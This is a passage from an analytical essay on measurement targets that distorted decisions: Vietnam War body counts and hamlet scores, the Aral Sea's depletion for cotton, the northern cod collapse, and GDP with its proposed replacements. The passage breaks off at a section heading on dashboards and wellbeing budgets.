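The clearest warning that the body count included civilians came from the Mekong Delta, a crowded farming region south of Saigon. The Ninth Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express there from December 1968 to May 1969 to bring more of the population under government control during the Paris peace talks. Julian Ewell, who commanded the division for most of that time, was known for demanding high body counts.

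The journalist Nick Turse gives the official results of Speedy Express in *A My Lai a Month*. The division claimed to have killed 10,899 enemy fighters and captured 748 weapons while losing 267 Americans. That is about 41 reported kills for each American death and one captured weapon for every 15 kills. The weapons ratio was much more suspicious than the one in McNamara's 1966 memorandum. He had noted that the enemy seemed to lose only one weapon for every six people, and suggested that many of the dead might be unarmed porters or bystanders.

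The division's explanation was that it had killed many people at night or from helicopters, when soldiers could not collect weapons, and that many guerrillas carried none. Some of this is plausible, since a rifle is easily lost in a canal. But a soldier firing from a helicopter at night had little chance of telling a guerrilla from a farmer. In 1970 an anonymous sergeant wrote to Westmoreland that troops in the division had shot people just for running away, and blamed commanders' demands for bodies.

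In 1969, American advisers told Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, that the division was raising its body count by killing civilians, according to The Nation's *The Pentagon Book Club*. In 1971, an American official told two *Newsweek* reporters who were investigating that as many as 5,000 of the dead might have been noncombatants. Abrams refused to be interviewed. In 1972, the army's inspector general concluded in a confidential report that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

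If these were all deaths and all of them entered the count, civilians made up 46 to 64% of the division's reported kills. But "casualties" can include the wounded, and some civilians surely died uncounted. The inspector general also could not establish an exact number, and was responding to *Newsweek*'s findings, so the two estimates are probably not independent. Still, the army itself thought that thousands of civilians had been killed or wounded, which makes it hard to dismiss the shortage of captured weapons as evidence that civilians were included in the count.

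An audit after the operation could have corrected the total by removing the farmers, but it could not have prevented their deaths. An audit during the operation might have done more good by denying officers credit for killing farmers. Instead, the army gave Ewell a larger command in April 1969, before the operation ended.

The body count was only one cause of the civilian deaths. Heavy firepower in a densely populated area and the hurry to take territory during the peace talks would have killed many civilians whatever the army measured. Other divisions also faced pressure for kills without reporting such lopsided results, so Ewell's own methods probably mattered a great deal. But judging commanders by the body count rewarded those methods and gave no weight to civilian lives. The army's rules of engagement protected civilians on paper, but a commander who broke them could add the victims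 to his body count.

### Whether the McNamara fallacy fits McNamara

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich described the "McNamara fallacy" in a 1971 speech to marketing executives. The first step is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it went. The second is to disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary number, which is misleading. The third is to presume that what is hard to measure is unimportant, which he called blindness. The fourth is to say that it does not exist, which he called suicide. According to a reader discussion at Sketchplanations, the idea came from Yankelovich's work with Ford, where McNamara had been an executive, so Yankelovich may not have been thinking mainly of body counts.

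According to a well-known story, Edward Lansdale, an air force general with long experience of guerrilla wars, told McNamara in 1962 that his list of measures lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary Vietnamese villagers. McNamara pencilled it in, asked what it meant, and then erased it because he could not measure it. Rufus Phillips, a colleague of Lansdale's, published the story more than forty years later, so the details may have been embellished.

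In the October 1966 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara put enemy deaths at more than 60,000 a year and called them the one thing clearly going well, but he saw no sign that enemy morale would break. He wrote that pacification, the effort to secure the countryside and win over its people, had "if anything gone backward". He also wrote that villagers expected the government's forces to leave and the Viet Cong to stay, and that they thought officials were corrupt and indifferent to their welfare. He judged the United States "no better, and if anything worse off" in what he called the "important war" for the support of the population.

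These judgements are about the same kind of thing he had supposedly erased from his list. His doubts also came partly from statistics. The loss and replacement figures in his November memorandum were a strong argument against sending more troops, and he might have believed in attrition for longer if he had looked at fewer numbers.

McNamara was much less frank in public. On 5 November 1966, three weeks after the October memorandum, he told reporters about a new study that put enemy deaths above 1,000 a week, but did not repeat his view that the enemy could replace them. He stayed in office until early 1968, as the number of American troops rose towards half a million, though he argued for smaller increases than the generals wanted. By then his main failing was letting the public keep believing in a measure he no longer trusted.

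### Too many indicators and no theory

The historian Gregory Daddis showed in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the army collected an enormous number of indicators besides body counts, on roads, villages, defections, rice, elections and much else, but lacked a theory of how any of them led to success. Commanders could not tell which ones mattered, and anyone determined to see progress could always find a few that were rising. The Pentagon's own papers support him. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War* fills twelve volumes, including separate ones on population security, pacification and inflation. Officers may also have found it hard to choose indicators because they were unsure what the war was for. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that almost 70% of the generals in Kinnard's survey were uncertain of its objectives.

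The Hamlet Evaluation System was the most ambitious attempt to find a better measure of progress than deaths. In the system's later form, a computer combined answers to 169 questions about a hamlet's security, politics and economy into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), then rounded it to a whole number. Air force planners saw only the rounded score when they used the ratings to help choose where to bomb.

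That rounding allowed Dell and Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, to estimate what the bombing did. They compared hamlets that had almost identical scores but were rounded to different ratings. Planners saw a 2 for a hamlet scoring 2.49 and a 3 for one scoring 2.51, and the lower rating made bombing more likely. If the lower-rated hamlets then did worse, bombing was the probable reason. Comparing all bombed hamlets with all others would have been misleading, because planners bombed places where the insurgents were already strong. The computer had not saved the exact scores, so Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct them from the original answers.

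They found that bombing strengthened the insurgents. Going from no bombing to the average level raised the chance that a hamlet had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. The average chance across the sample was 38%. The same increase in bombing made the local government 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes. Worse security then reduced the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

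The estimates strictly apply only to hamlets near the rounding thresholds, and bombing might have had different effects on remote enemy bases. Many of the results also come from the evaluation system that produced the scores, but *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* uses military records and opinion surveys as well, so the finding does not depend on one set of officials' reports.

The hamlet score measured far more of what mattered than the body count did, including whether a village had a working government. Its use still led to harm because planners assumed that bombing an insecure hamlet would make it safer, and they treated a falling score as a reason to bomb again. The system already contained data showing the mistake, but apparently nobody at the time compared hamlets with scores on either side of a threshold.

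Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The army was responsible for one side and relied more on firepower, while the marines were responsible for the other and put more effort into protecting and working with villagers. Insurgents attacked less often on the marines' side, and people there had a better opinion of the Americans. The two forces differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding. As Dell and Querubin point out, it also does not show whether the marines' approach was better than not intervening.

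## Production targets met by running down natural stocks: the Aral Sea and northern cod

The Soviet cotton industry and the Newfoundland cod fishery both produced good yearly figures for a long time, partly by using up a natural stock faster than it was replaced. In Central Asia the stock was the water in the Aral Sea, and off Newfoundland it was the cod themselves. Most of the reported output was real, including most of the cod that trawlers reported in the 1980s, whereas many of the enemy deaths that American units reported in Vietnam never happened.

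A stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus what flowed in, minus what flowed out. Suppose a reservoir holds 1,000 units of water, gains 50 a year and supplies 70. It can supply 70 for fifty years, and during that time its supply figures match those of a reservoir that gains 70. In the fifty-first year the supply drops to 50. Anyone who measured the water level would have had decades of warning, but would also have needed a reason to act on it. German foresters may have made a similar mistake with the soil under spruce, which they did not measure. Soviet officials could see that the Aral Sea was falling and let it fall. Canadian officials tried to measure the cod stock, but their estimates were badly wrong.

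### How cotton used up the Aral Sea

The Aral Sea lies in the desert between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. No river flows out of it, so it loses water almost entirely by evaporation. In 1960 it covered about 67,000 square kilometres and was the world's fourth largest lake. Evaporation removed roughly a metre of water a year, and rain and snow replaced a little over a tenth of that. To stay level, the lake needed nearly 60 cubic kilometres of water a year from its two rivers, the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, and it received about that much.

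If the rivers bring less water, the lake shrinks, and its smaller surface loses less to evaporation. The shrinking stops once evaporation matches the new inflow. Half the old inflow would support a lake of about half the old area, and with no inflow the lake would eventually dry up.

Farmers had irrigated about five million hectares in the Aral Sea region by 1960, yet the lake's level had varied by less than a metre since 1910. Resources' *The disappearing Aral Sea* explains that canals had mostly taken water that the rivers would have lost anyway, through seepage and evaporation along their banks and in their deltas. Half a century of experience therefore suggested that irrigation barely affected the lake. But once canals had captured most of the water previously lost this way, further irrigation reduced the flow into the lake.

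Soviet leaders set cotton quotas for the Central Asian republics to supply the country's own mills and provide a surplus for export. Farms increased production mainly by irrigating new land rather than by raising yields, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Asia's Environments*. The Karakum Canal, begun in 1954, eventually carried water from the Amu Darya 1,300 kilometres into the desert. Reported Soviet cotton output roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980, though Uzbek officials made up some of the later harvest figures. The Aral Sea still received about 50 cubic kilometres of river water in 1965, but almost none in several years of the early 1980s.

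In *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, the geographer Philip Micklin reports that the sea's level fell by nearly 13 metres and its area by 40% between 1960 and 1987. The retreating shoreline left former ports far from the water. Evaporation left salt behind, and the lake became too salty for its native fish. Fishing crews had landed 48,000 tons in 1957, but commercial fishing had ended by the early 1980s.

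### What Soviet planners expected

Soviet specialists foresaw that the Aral Sea would shrink, and many approved. National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'* reports that they thought the lake worth sacrificing to irrigate the desert. According to Micklin, they concluded that a cubic metre of river water would earn far more on a cotton field than in the lake. Some thought it desirable to reduce the lake to a pool of brine.

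Multinational Monitor (1990) describes planners who were more careless than calculating. It reports that at the end of the 1960s the Soviet water ministry, without considering the Aral, ordered the republics to take more water from the rivers, although several scientists had warned that the sea would shrink. Both accounts may be right, since a ministry could easily ignore a question its experts had already answered in its favour. Objecting was also difficult. Aleksandr Asarin, an engineer at the state institute that designed large water projects, later said he had pointed out in 1964 that the lake was doomed. But the Politburo had approved the plans, and nobody at a lower level would contradict them.

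The planners' main mistake was to expect a hard crust on the dry lake bed to hold down the more harmful salts. Some even hoped to farm there. Instead, storms spread salt and farm chemicals over the surrounding fields and villages. Officials had weighed the loss of the lake and accepted it, but they had dismissed the dust as a minor risk. A fuller calculation might still have favoured a lot of irrigation, because millions of people depended on it for their living, but it could hardly have justified unlined canals that leaked much of their water into the sand.

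People near the Aral Sea have had high rates of anaemia, tuberculosis and infant death. It is hard to say how much of this came from the lake's shrinking, because the same people were poor, drank polluted river water and worked in fields that aircraft sprayed with pesticides. Some of the illness therefore came from growing cotton and would have occurred even if the lake had stayed full.

### The northern and southern lakes

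The Soviet parliament declared the Aral a disaster area in March 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December, but the end of Soviet planning brought the lake little relief. Cotton still earned foreign currency, and independent Uzbekistan kept its own production quotas until 2020. Micklin records in *Irrigation in the Aral Sea Basin* that farmers were irrigating 8.1 million hectares in 2010, slightly more than in Soviet times, with somewhat less water.

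The falling water split the Aral Sea in two. The Syr Darya feeds the small northern part, in Kazakhstan, and the Amu Darya feeds the much larger southern part, mostly in Uzbekistan. Water from the northern part drained south through a channel and evaporated. Local people blocked the channel with an earth dam in the 1990s, but it failed in 1999. In 2005 Kazakhstan finished a stronger one, the Kok-Aral dam, with World Bank support. The northern lake reached its planned level within about eight months, though engineers had expected it to take years.

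Such a modest dam worked because the northern lake, which covers about 3,300 square kilometres, needs only about three cubic kilometres of river water a year, and even a heavily used Syr Darya supplies more than that. The water became less salty and fish came back from the river. Crews now catch about 8,000 tonnes a year, a sixth of the whole Aral Sea's catch in 1957. Kazakhstan plans to raise the dam and enlarge the lake.

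The southern part has not recovered. Its shallow eastern basin dried out completely in 2014 and now holds water only in wetter periods. The deeper western basin survives but is far too salty for fish. *The Aral Sea*, a 2020 history of the lake, suggests that people might partly preserve the western basin, though the plans need much more environmental and economic study. Uzbekistan has planted shrubs across large areas of the old bed to hold down the dust.

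### The largest catch a fish stock can sustain

A shrinking lake loses less water each year, which gives it some protection. A shrinking fish stock has less protection, because below a certain size it also produces fewer new fish. The fisheries scientist Milner Schaefer described this in a simple model in 1954. If *B* is the weight of fish in the sea, *K* the weight the sea would hold without fishing, and *r* the growth rate when fish have plenty of room, then the stock adds this much in a year:

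surplus = *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*)

A tiny stock adds little because it has few fish to grow and breed, and a stock near *K* adds little because the fish compete for food. The surplus, *rB* − *rB*²/*K*, peaks between these extremes, where its slope, *r* − 2*rB*/*K*, is zero. This happens when *B* is half of *K*, and the surplus is then *rK*/4, the maximum sustainable yield.

If *r* is 0.4 and *K* is 2 million tonnes, the maximum yield is 200,000 tonnes a year, from a stock of 1 million. If the stock is really 600,000 tonnes, it adds 0.4 × 600,000 × 0.7, or 168,000 tonnes, in a year, so a catch of 200,000 shrinks it by 32,000. The next year it adds less, so the same catch shrinks it by more.

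| Year | Stock at start (tonnes) | Added that year | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 168,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 531,000 | 156,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 434,000 | 136,000 | 200,000 |
| 7 | 290,000 | 99,000 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 190,000 | 69,000 | 200,000 |
| 9 | 58,000 | 23,000 | 81,000 at most |

The fleet lands its full quota for eight years and then runs out of fish.

A quota set as a share of the stock is safer. Taking 20% of 600,000 tonnes gives a catch of 120,000, so the stock grows. But if managers believe there are a million tonnes, they set the quota at 200,000, and the stock starts to decline as in the table.

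In 1977 the Canadian biologist Peter Larkin published an "epitaph" for maximum sustainable yield. He objected that a fleet catching several populations together will wipe out the slow-growing ones if it fishes at the best rate for the fast-growing ones. Species also eat one another, so managers cannot get the maximum from all of them at once. Heavy fishing leaves few old fish, which makes a stock more vulnerable to a run of bad breeding years. The largest catch also may not be the most profitable.

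Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused*, accept that people have misused the idea but think Schaefer's model is still useful if managers treat the maximum as a limit. If managers aim exactly at it, the stock will be below its most productive size about half the time. In Schaefer's equation, the example stock fished at 80% of the rate that gives the maximum settles at 1.2 million tonnes and yields 192,000 tonnes a year. Taking the remaining 4% of the maximum catch would leave 200,000 fewer tonnes of fish in the sea. Pauly and Froese recommend keeping stocks at about 60% of *K*, although this does not address Larkin's objection about fleets that catch many species together.

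### Canada's target after 1977

Northern cod live off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. In the century before 1950, crews caught about 250,000 tonnes a year. Foreign trawlers then arrived in large numbers, and the catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 before falling to 139,000 in 1978. The first quotas, from 1973 to 1976, were based on the fishing rate that would give the largest yield from each generation of fish, and they were so high that the fleets could not fill them.

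In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast, removed most of the foreign ships and adopted a more cautious rule. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, scientists at the federal fisheries department, describe the rule in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. It was based on a fishing rate called F0.1. As fishing increases, each extra unit of effort adds less to the catch, and F0.1 is the rate at which an extra unit adds a tenth as much as the first unit did. This is always below the rate for maximum yield. Until 1983 Canada aimed for only 80% of F0.1 to let the cod rebuild, and from 1984 it aimed for F0.1 itself.

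For northern cod, the target fishing mortality rate, F0.1, was 0.20. Fisheries scientists express deaths as continuous rates, and with their usual assumption of 0.2 for natural deaths, this target means catching about 16% of the available fish each year. A review panel led by Leslie Harris concluded in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (1990) that the actual rate had been at least double the target since 1977. By 1990 it was 0.45 or more, or about a third of the available fish each year. The collapse was therefore not the result of a government policy of aiming for the maximum yield.

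### Why catch rates stayed high

The department's scientists estimated the stock from the ages of the fish in the catch, then adjusted the result using the trawlers' catch per hour and a research ship's yearly survey. Catch per hour, an attractive proxy because fishing companies produce it for free, can stay high while a stock falls. Cod gather offshore in winter to spawn. If seven out of ten shoals disappear and the other three stay as dense as before, a captain with good sonar can find one of them and fill the net almost as fast.

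Crews were also becoming more efficient. The trawlers' catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and Baird and colleagues later attributed part of the rise to greater efficiency. The research survey always gave a lower estimate of the stock than the catch rate did, and the scientists usually chose a figure midway between the two, without any particular reason to weight them equally.

In 1986 the survey found far more cod than in either of the two previous surveys. The water had been unusually cold in those earlier years, so the scientists suspected that the survey had missed fish. The 1986 result therefore looked like a return to normal and helped persuade them in 1987 that the stock was about 1.5 million tonnes. A later assessment showed that the 1986 result had been a fluke, and that the stock that year had been only about 60% of the 1987 estimate. In the worked example, the true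 stock is also 60% of what managers believe.

Researchers disagree about how much the trawlers' figures were to blame. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, treat overestimation as a major risk wherever scientists rely on commercial catch rates. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) re-estimated the stock from the research surveys alone. He agreed that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but found no evidence that scientists' assumption about how catch rates follow stock size had been a significant factor in the collapse. The dense shoals are therefore only part of the explanation, and the misleading result in 1986 came from the research surveys, which were supposed to be more reliable.

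### What inshore fishers reported

Inshore fishers worked from small boats with traps, lines and nets, and waited for the cod to come to the coast each summer. They could not chase the remaining shoals, so their catches were more likely to fall when fish became scarce. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a paper for Canada's parliament, gives the figures.

| Year | Inshore catch (thousand tonnes) | Offshore catch | Total | Quota |
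|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 81 | 57 | 138 | 135 |
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 | 230 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 251 | 266 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 269 | 266 |
| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 219 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 190 |

Between 1982 and 1986 the inshore catch fell by more than a third, but the total catch rose because trawlers were taking more. Inshore fishers said publicly that the stock was in trouble, and in 1986 their association had the official estimates reviewed by university biologists, who judged them too high. A government task group suggested other explanations for the poor inshore catches, including changes in the water and food supply, slower growth and crews switching to other species. It also listed possible causes related to fishing, such as trawlers concentrating on the groups of cod that migrated inshore.

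The warning was harder to read at the time than it seems now, because inshore catches had varied with water temperature for centuries and in 1990, two years before the fishery closed, they were back at their 1982 level. Still, Harris thought the fishers' growing scepticism could have prompted a closer look at known weaknesses in the assessments if officials had been less committed to believing that their strategy was working.

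### From the 1989 warning to the moratorium

By early 1989 the scientists had corrected most of their error. They calculated that the F0.1 rule allowed a catch of 125,000 tonnes that year, less than half the previous quota. The minister set the quota at 235,000 tonnes to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". In 1990 the government accepted most of the Harris panel's recommendations but refused to cut that year's quota any further.

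One reason was that too many people now depended on the fish. In 1982 a federal task force had projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987, and companies had borrowed heavily to buy ships and build processing plants. Even the modest cuts of 1989 and 1990 led companies to plan the closure of five offshore plants.

Fleets caught about 620,000 tonnes of northern cod from 1989 to 1991. If they had taken only 125,000 tonnes a year, they would have caught about 250,000 tonnes less, a large amount compared with the whole stock remaining in 1992, which was somewhere between 520,000 and 640,000 tonnes. The stock of fish old enough to spawn had fallen from about 400,000 tonnes to around 100,000 in four years. Some of the overfishing was outside Canada's control. By Canadian estimates, foreign ships caught nearly 49,000 tonnes in 1991, mostly just beyond the 200-mile limit.

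The government closed the fishery on 2 July 1992, initially for two years, but it stayed mostly closed for 32. More than 20,000 people lost their work at once, according to the Bangor Daily News. Emery estimates that in 1991 the fishery was worth over $700 million to the Canadian economy and supported 31,000 jobs, directly and indirectly. The government budgeted C$1.9 billion for one of its support programmes for fishery workers. Newfoundland and Labrador's population fell by about a tenth between 1991 and 2001, as people left to look for work elsewhere.

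### Whether fishing alone destroyed the stock

Some scientists at the time thought that natural causes, rather than fishing, had killed the cod. The early 1990s were extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. Myers and Cadigan (1994) tested this explanation in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* and rejected it in favour of overfishing. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman also found no sign in *Why do fish stocks collapse?* that six Canadian cod populations had been producing fewer young fish before they collapsed, though the analysis would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%.

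Natural deaths play a much larger role in the fisheries department's current model. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the natural death rate peaks at 2.5 around 1992–94, up from less than 0.4. Taken literally, a rate of 2.5 means that 92% of the fish die in a year. Models cannot easily separate natural deaths from unreported fishing deaths, so some of these may have been unrecorded catches, including small cod that crews threw back dead. The peak also came too late to excuse the overfishing of the 1980s, when fleets were catching cod at twice the intended rate. Most likely, overfishing had left the stock small and short of older fish when cold and hunger struck, but nobody has settled how much each contributed.

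### Fisheries that recovered

Cod in the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, were also depleted in the late 1980s. The two governments cut quotas sharply, and the stock recovered within a few years. By 2013 it was larger than it had been for decades, though it has since declined again. The recovery was not due to the quotas alone, because those cod had better water conditions and more food than the cod off Newfoundland.

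Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020) compiled assessments of fish stocks that supply about half of the world's marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached managers' target levels. In regions with little management, fishing rates were about three times as high as among the assessed stocks, and stocks were about half as large. Countries that can afford surveys can also afford to enforce quotas, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to measuring. The assessments may also be too optimistic. Graham Edgar and colleagues (2024) compared old and new assessments of 230 stocks and found that scientists had often overestimated the size of depleted stocks, and that some reported recoveries disappeared when later data were added.

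### The reopened cod fishery

Canada ended the northern cod moratorium in June 2024 with a commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes. National Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery* reports that the Department of Fisheries and Oceans (DFO) had advised the minister to keep the moratorium, while political advisers argued that reopening would be "politically a victory". Noel Cadigan, who had studied the collapse with Myers thirty years earlier, was "baffled" by the decision, according to Saving Seafood (2024). Oceana Canada, a conservation group, warned that the department projected that the stock would fall back into the "critical zone" within a few years.

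So far the stock has grown. The department's estimate of the spawning stock rose from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. The quota rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) puts the new total harvest rate at 12% and calls the stock healthy for the first time since the moratorium.

But that word depends on a standard that changed in 2023. Until then, the department set the upper limit of the critical zone at the average spawning stock of the 1980s, more than 800,000 tonnes. It now uses 40% of the stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield, or about 240,000 tonnes. By the old standard, the cod would still be in the critical zone. A lower standard may be right if the sea can now feed fewer cod, since capelin, which cod eat, have not returned to their old numbers. But the department admits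 that its revisions have made the stock's status look better than its growth alone would justify.

The measurements are also inconsistent. Fishers have returned fewer tags from marked fish than the size of the catch would suggest, and the department has left recent tagging data out of its model until it can find out why. Nobody directly measures the catch from the recreational fishery, which the government expanded to seven days a week in 2026.

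Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, wanted all catches combined to stay at the previous season's limit of 42,867 tonnes. At that level, the department projects a 36% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026. The chance rises to 44% at about 64,000 tonnes, which is close to what critics expect fleets and recreational fishers to take under the new quota. The difference is fairly small, and these figures don't suggest another collapse soon. Trawlers and other larger vessels now have 20% of the quota, up from 6% in 2024.

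## GDP as a policy goal and the attempts to replace it

While trawlers were overfishing northern cod in the 1980s, their catch added to Canada's gross domestic product (GDP), but the shrinking stock did not reduce it. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year, minus the value of the goods and services used up in production. Governments have treated its growth as a goal since soon after the Second World War, although the economist who produced the first official American figures for national income warned against reading them as a measure of welfare.

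### What GDP counts and omits

Suppose a logging company on an island sells logs to a sawmill for 100, and the sawmill turns them into boards, which it sells to households for 160. The logging company has added 100 in value and the sawmill 60, so the island's GDP is 160. Adding up the two sales would count the logs twice and give 260.

GDP would still be 160 if the company had cut trees faster than they grew, if its workers had given up their weekends, or if one family had received all the income. GDP also leaves out unpaid care. If two parents each start paying the other 20 to look after the other's child, GDP rises to 200, although the children get no more care than before. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026) add that GDP rises when somebody cleans up an oil spill.

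Statisticians had reasons for leaving unpaid care out of GDP. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, a draft introduction to the current international accounting standard, explains that large estimated values for unpaid work could obscure what is happening in markets. Everybody who cooked a family dinner would also count as self-employed, which would make unemployment almost impossible by definition. Home-grown vegetables do count toward GDP, because a household could decide to sell them after the harvest. The draft acknowledges that leaving out unpaid services seriously limits GDP as a measure of economic well-being, and says nobody should use it as a direct measure of well-being.

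### Kuznets's warning and the postwar targets

In 1932 the US Senate asked for estimates of national income during the Depression. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) explains that Robert La Follette, the senator behind the request, wanted more federal spending and needed better information on where it should go. The economist Simon Kuznets ran the study and wrote most of the report, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934).

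Kuznets told Congress that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", as quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026). Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces more of the warning, in which Kuznets objected to claims that a country with twice the income of another was twice "as well off". He thought that a single definite number made people forget how much its author had decided to leave out. One such omission was unpaid family work, which Kuznets considered part of family life and separate from the "business life of the nation".

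A few years later Kuznets proposed subtracting spending that did people no good, including spending on weapons. According to the economist Diane Coyle, quoted in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, this idea lost because the president would soon want to know how much the country could produce in a war, and would not want a measure that fell when the government bought weapons.

The new figures were also useful for fighting recessions. John Maynard Keynes argued that each extra pound of public spending raises total output by more than a pound, because the people who receive it spend part of it again. If this multiplier is 2.5 and output has fallen by £100 billion, the government needs to spend an extra £40 billion to restore it. That calculation requires a measure of all spending, whether or not it benefits anyone.

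Van de Ven (2022) traces how national accounts spread after the Second World War through the Marshall Plan of American aid to Europe and the first worldwide standard in 1953. International organizations began using the figures to decide which countries could borrow and how much each member should contribute. In 1961 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set its members a joint target of 50% growth over the decade.

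### Growth targets and pollution in China

A government may protect something even if GDP leaves it out. The United States passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970 because voters wanted cleaner air, although it was given no value in the national accounts. Leaving something out of GDP is more likely to be harmful where officials' careers depend on growth and residents cannot vote them out, as in China.

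From the 1980s, the Chinese Communist Party judged local leaders largely by economic growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose their posts. Provinces and cities often set higher targets than the government above them had asked for, and some falsified the results.

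Ruixue Jia tested whether these incentives increased pollution in *Pollution for Promotion* (2017). Provincial governors have better career prospects if they have a personal connection to one of the party's top leaders, but they still need good growth figures. A governor can gain such a connection by luck when a former colleague joins the top leadership, and Jia found that industrial pollution rose in provinces where this happened. This fits the idea that governors accepted more pollution when they expected a bigger reward for growth. But connected governors might also have attracted more factories or escaped punishment for breaking environmental rules, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

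A later change in the targets gives clearer evidence that incentives mattered. From 2006 the central government held local officials responsible for cutting chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water. Matthew Kahn and colleagues (2015) studied rivers at provincial borders, where officials had had little reason to act because the dirty water flowed into the next province. After the change, chemical oxygen demand fell at the borders, but levels of heavy metals such as lead and mercury, which had no target, did not.

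Officials also reduced water pollution mainly where it was measured. A monitoring station detects only pollution released upstream of it. Guojun He and colleagues (2020) compared polluting factories just upstream of stations with similar ones just downstream. The upstream factories released more than 57% less organic pollution but were more than 24% less productive, so the clean-up was expensive. The productivity gap appeared only after the government tied promotions to water quality, and it was largest in cities whose leaders had the most to gain from promotion.

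Together these studies make a good case that rewarding officials for growth damaged air and water quality, which the target omitted. They do not show that growth targets caused most of China's pollution. Victorian Britain had terrible smog before anyone calculated GDP, and China would have burned a great deal of coal however it promoted officials. Growth also had huge benefits, including lifting nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty by the World Bank's measure. But some of the damage was avoidable. Once the government made clean air a priority, fine-particle pollution fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2021, according to researchers at the University of Chicago, while the economy grew by more than half.

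### Subtracting what production uses up

One way to improve GDP as a measure is to subtract losses from it. China tried this in 2006, when two government agencies published a "green GDP" and estimated that pollution had cost about 3% of output in 2004. Provincial governments objected because the adjustment made their growth look worse, and the agencies never officially published the next year's report.

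In June 2025 the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) revised the international standard and recommended it to all member states. The revision gives more prominence to net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear on buildings and machines and, for the first time, minus the depletion of natural resources. If the island's loggers cut standing timber worth 40 more than the new growth, and their equipment lost 10 in value, the island's GDP of 160 becomes a net domestic product of 110.

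The Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts (2024), which led the revision, called growth in net domestic product the "conceptually preferred" measure of economic growth, to be used alongside GDP growth. This is partly a return to Kuznets, whose 1934 estimates also subtracted the capital equipment used up in production. According to an International Monetary Fund article republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business group, net domestic product is typically 10 to 25% lower than GDP. Most of the difference is ordinary wear on capital, and the depletion of natural resources matters a lot only in countries that depend on mining, oil or similar industries.

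*The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability* (Harper, 2025) lists other changes, including standard tables of household income by tenths of the population and clearer rules for timber and fish. Countries have until about 2030 to adopt them. Unpaid care stays outside the main accounts, although the standard encourages countries to estimate it separately.

The new rules would have counted overfishing of northern cod as a cost, but Canadian scientists overestimated the stock, so accounts based on their estimates would have shown too little depletion, or none.

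### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index since 1990. It converts a country's health, education and income into scores between 0 and 1, using fixed minimum and maximum values:

- health = (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20)
- education = the average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (adults' average years of schooling / 15)
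- income = (ln *y* − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100), where *y* is national income per person in dollars adjusted for local prices

The index is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. A country with a life expectancy of 72, 13.5 expected years of schooling for children, an average of 9 years of schooling among adults, and an income of $12,000 has scores of 0.80, 0.675 and 0.723, which give an index of 0.731. Because the scores are multiplied, a country cannot fully make up for very poor health with very high income. The income score uses a logarithm, so an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one.

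The formula sets a rate of exchange between income and life expectancy, even though its three scores have equal weight, which sounds neutral. The table shows how much yearly income per person each of three hypothetical countries could lose and still keep the same index if its life expectancy rose by one year.

| Life expectancy | Income per person | Income loss that offsets one more year of life |
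|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1,500 | about $100 |
| 72 | $12,000 | about $1,040 |
| 82 | $60,000 | about $5,800 |

In 2012 the economist Martin Ravallion criticized the Human Development Index for putting a far lower monetary value on a year of life in poor countries than in rich ones. Defenders reply that the index measures people's opportunities and was never meant to put a price on life. But a government trying to raise its score would still face the index's trade-off between income and years of life, whatever the designers intended. The index also leaves out pollution, the depletion of natural resources, leisure and the distribution of income within a country.

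### Dashboards and wellbeing budgets
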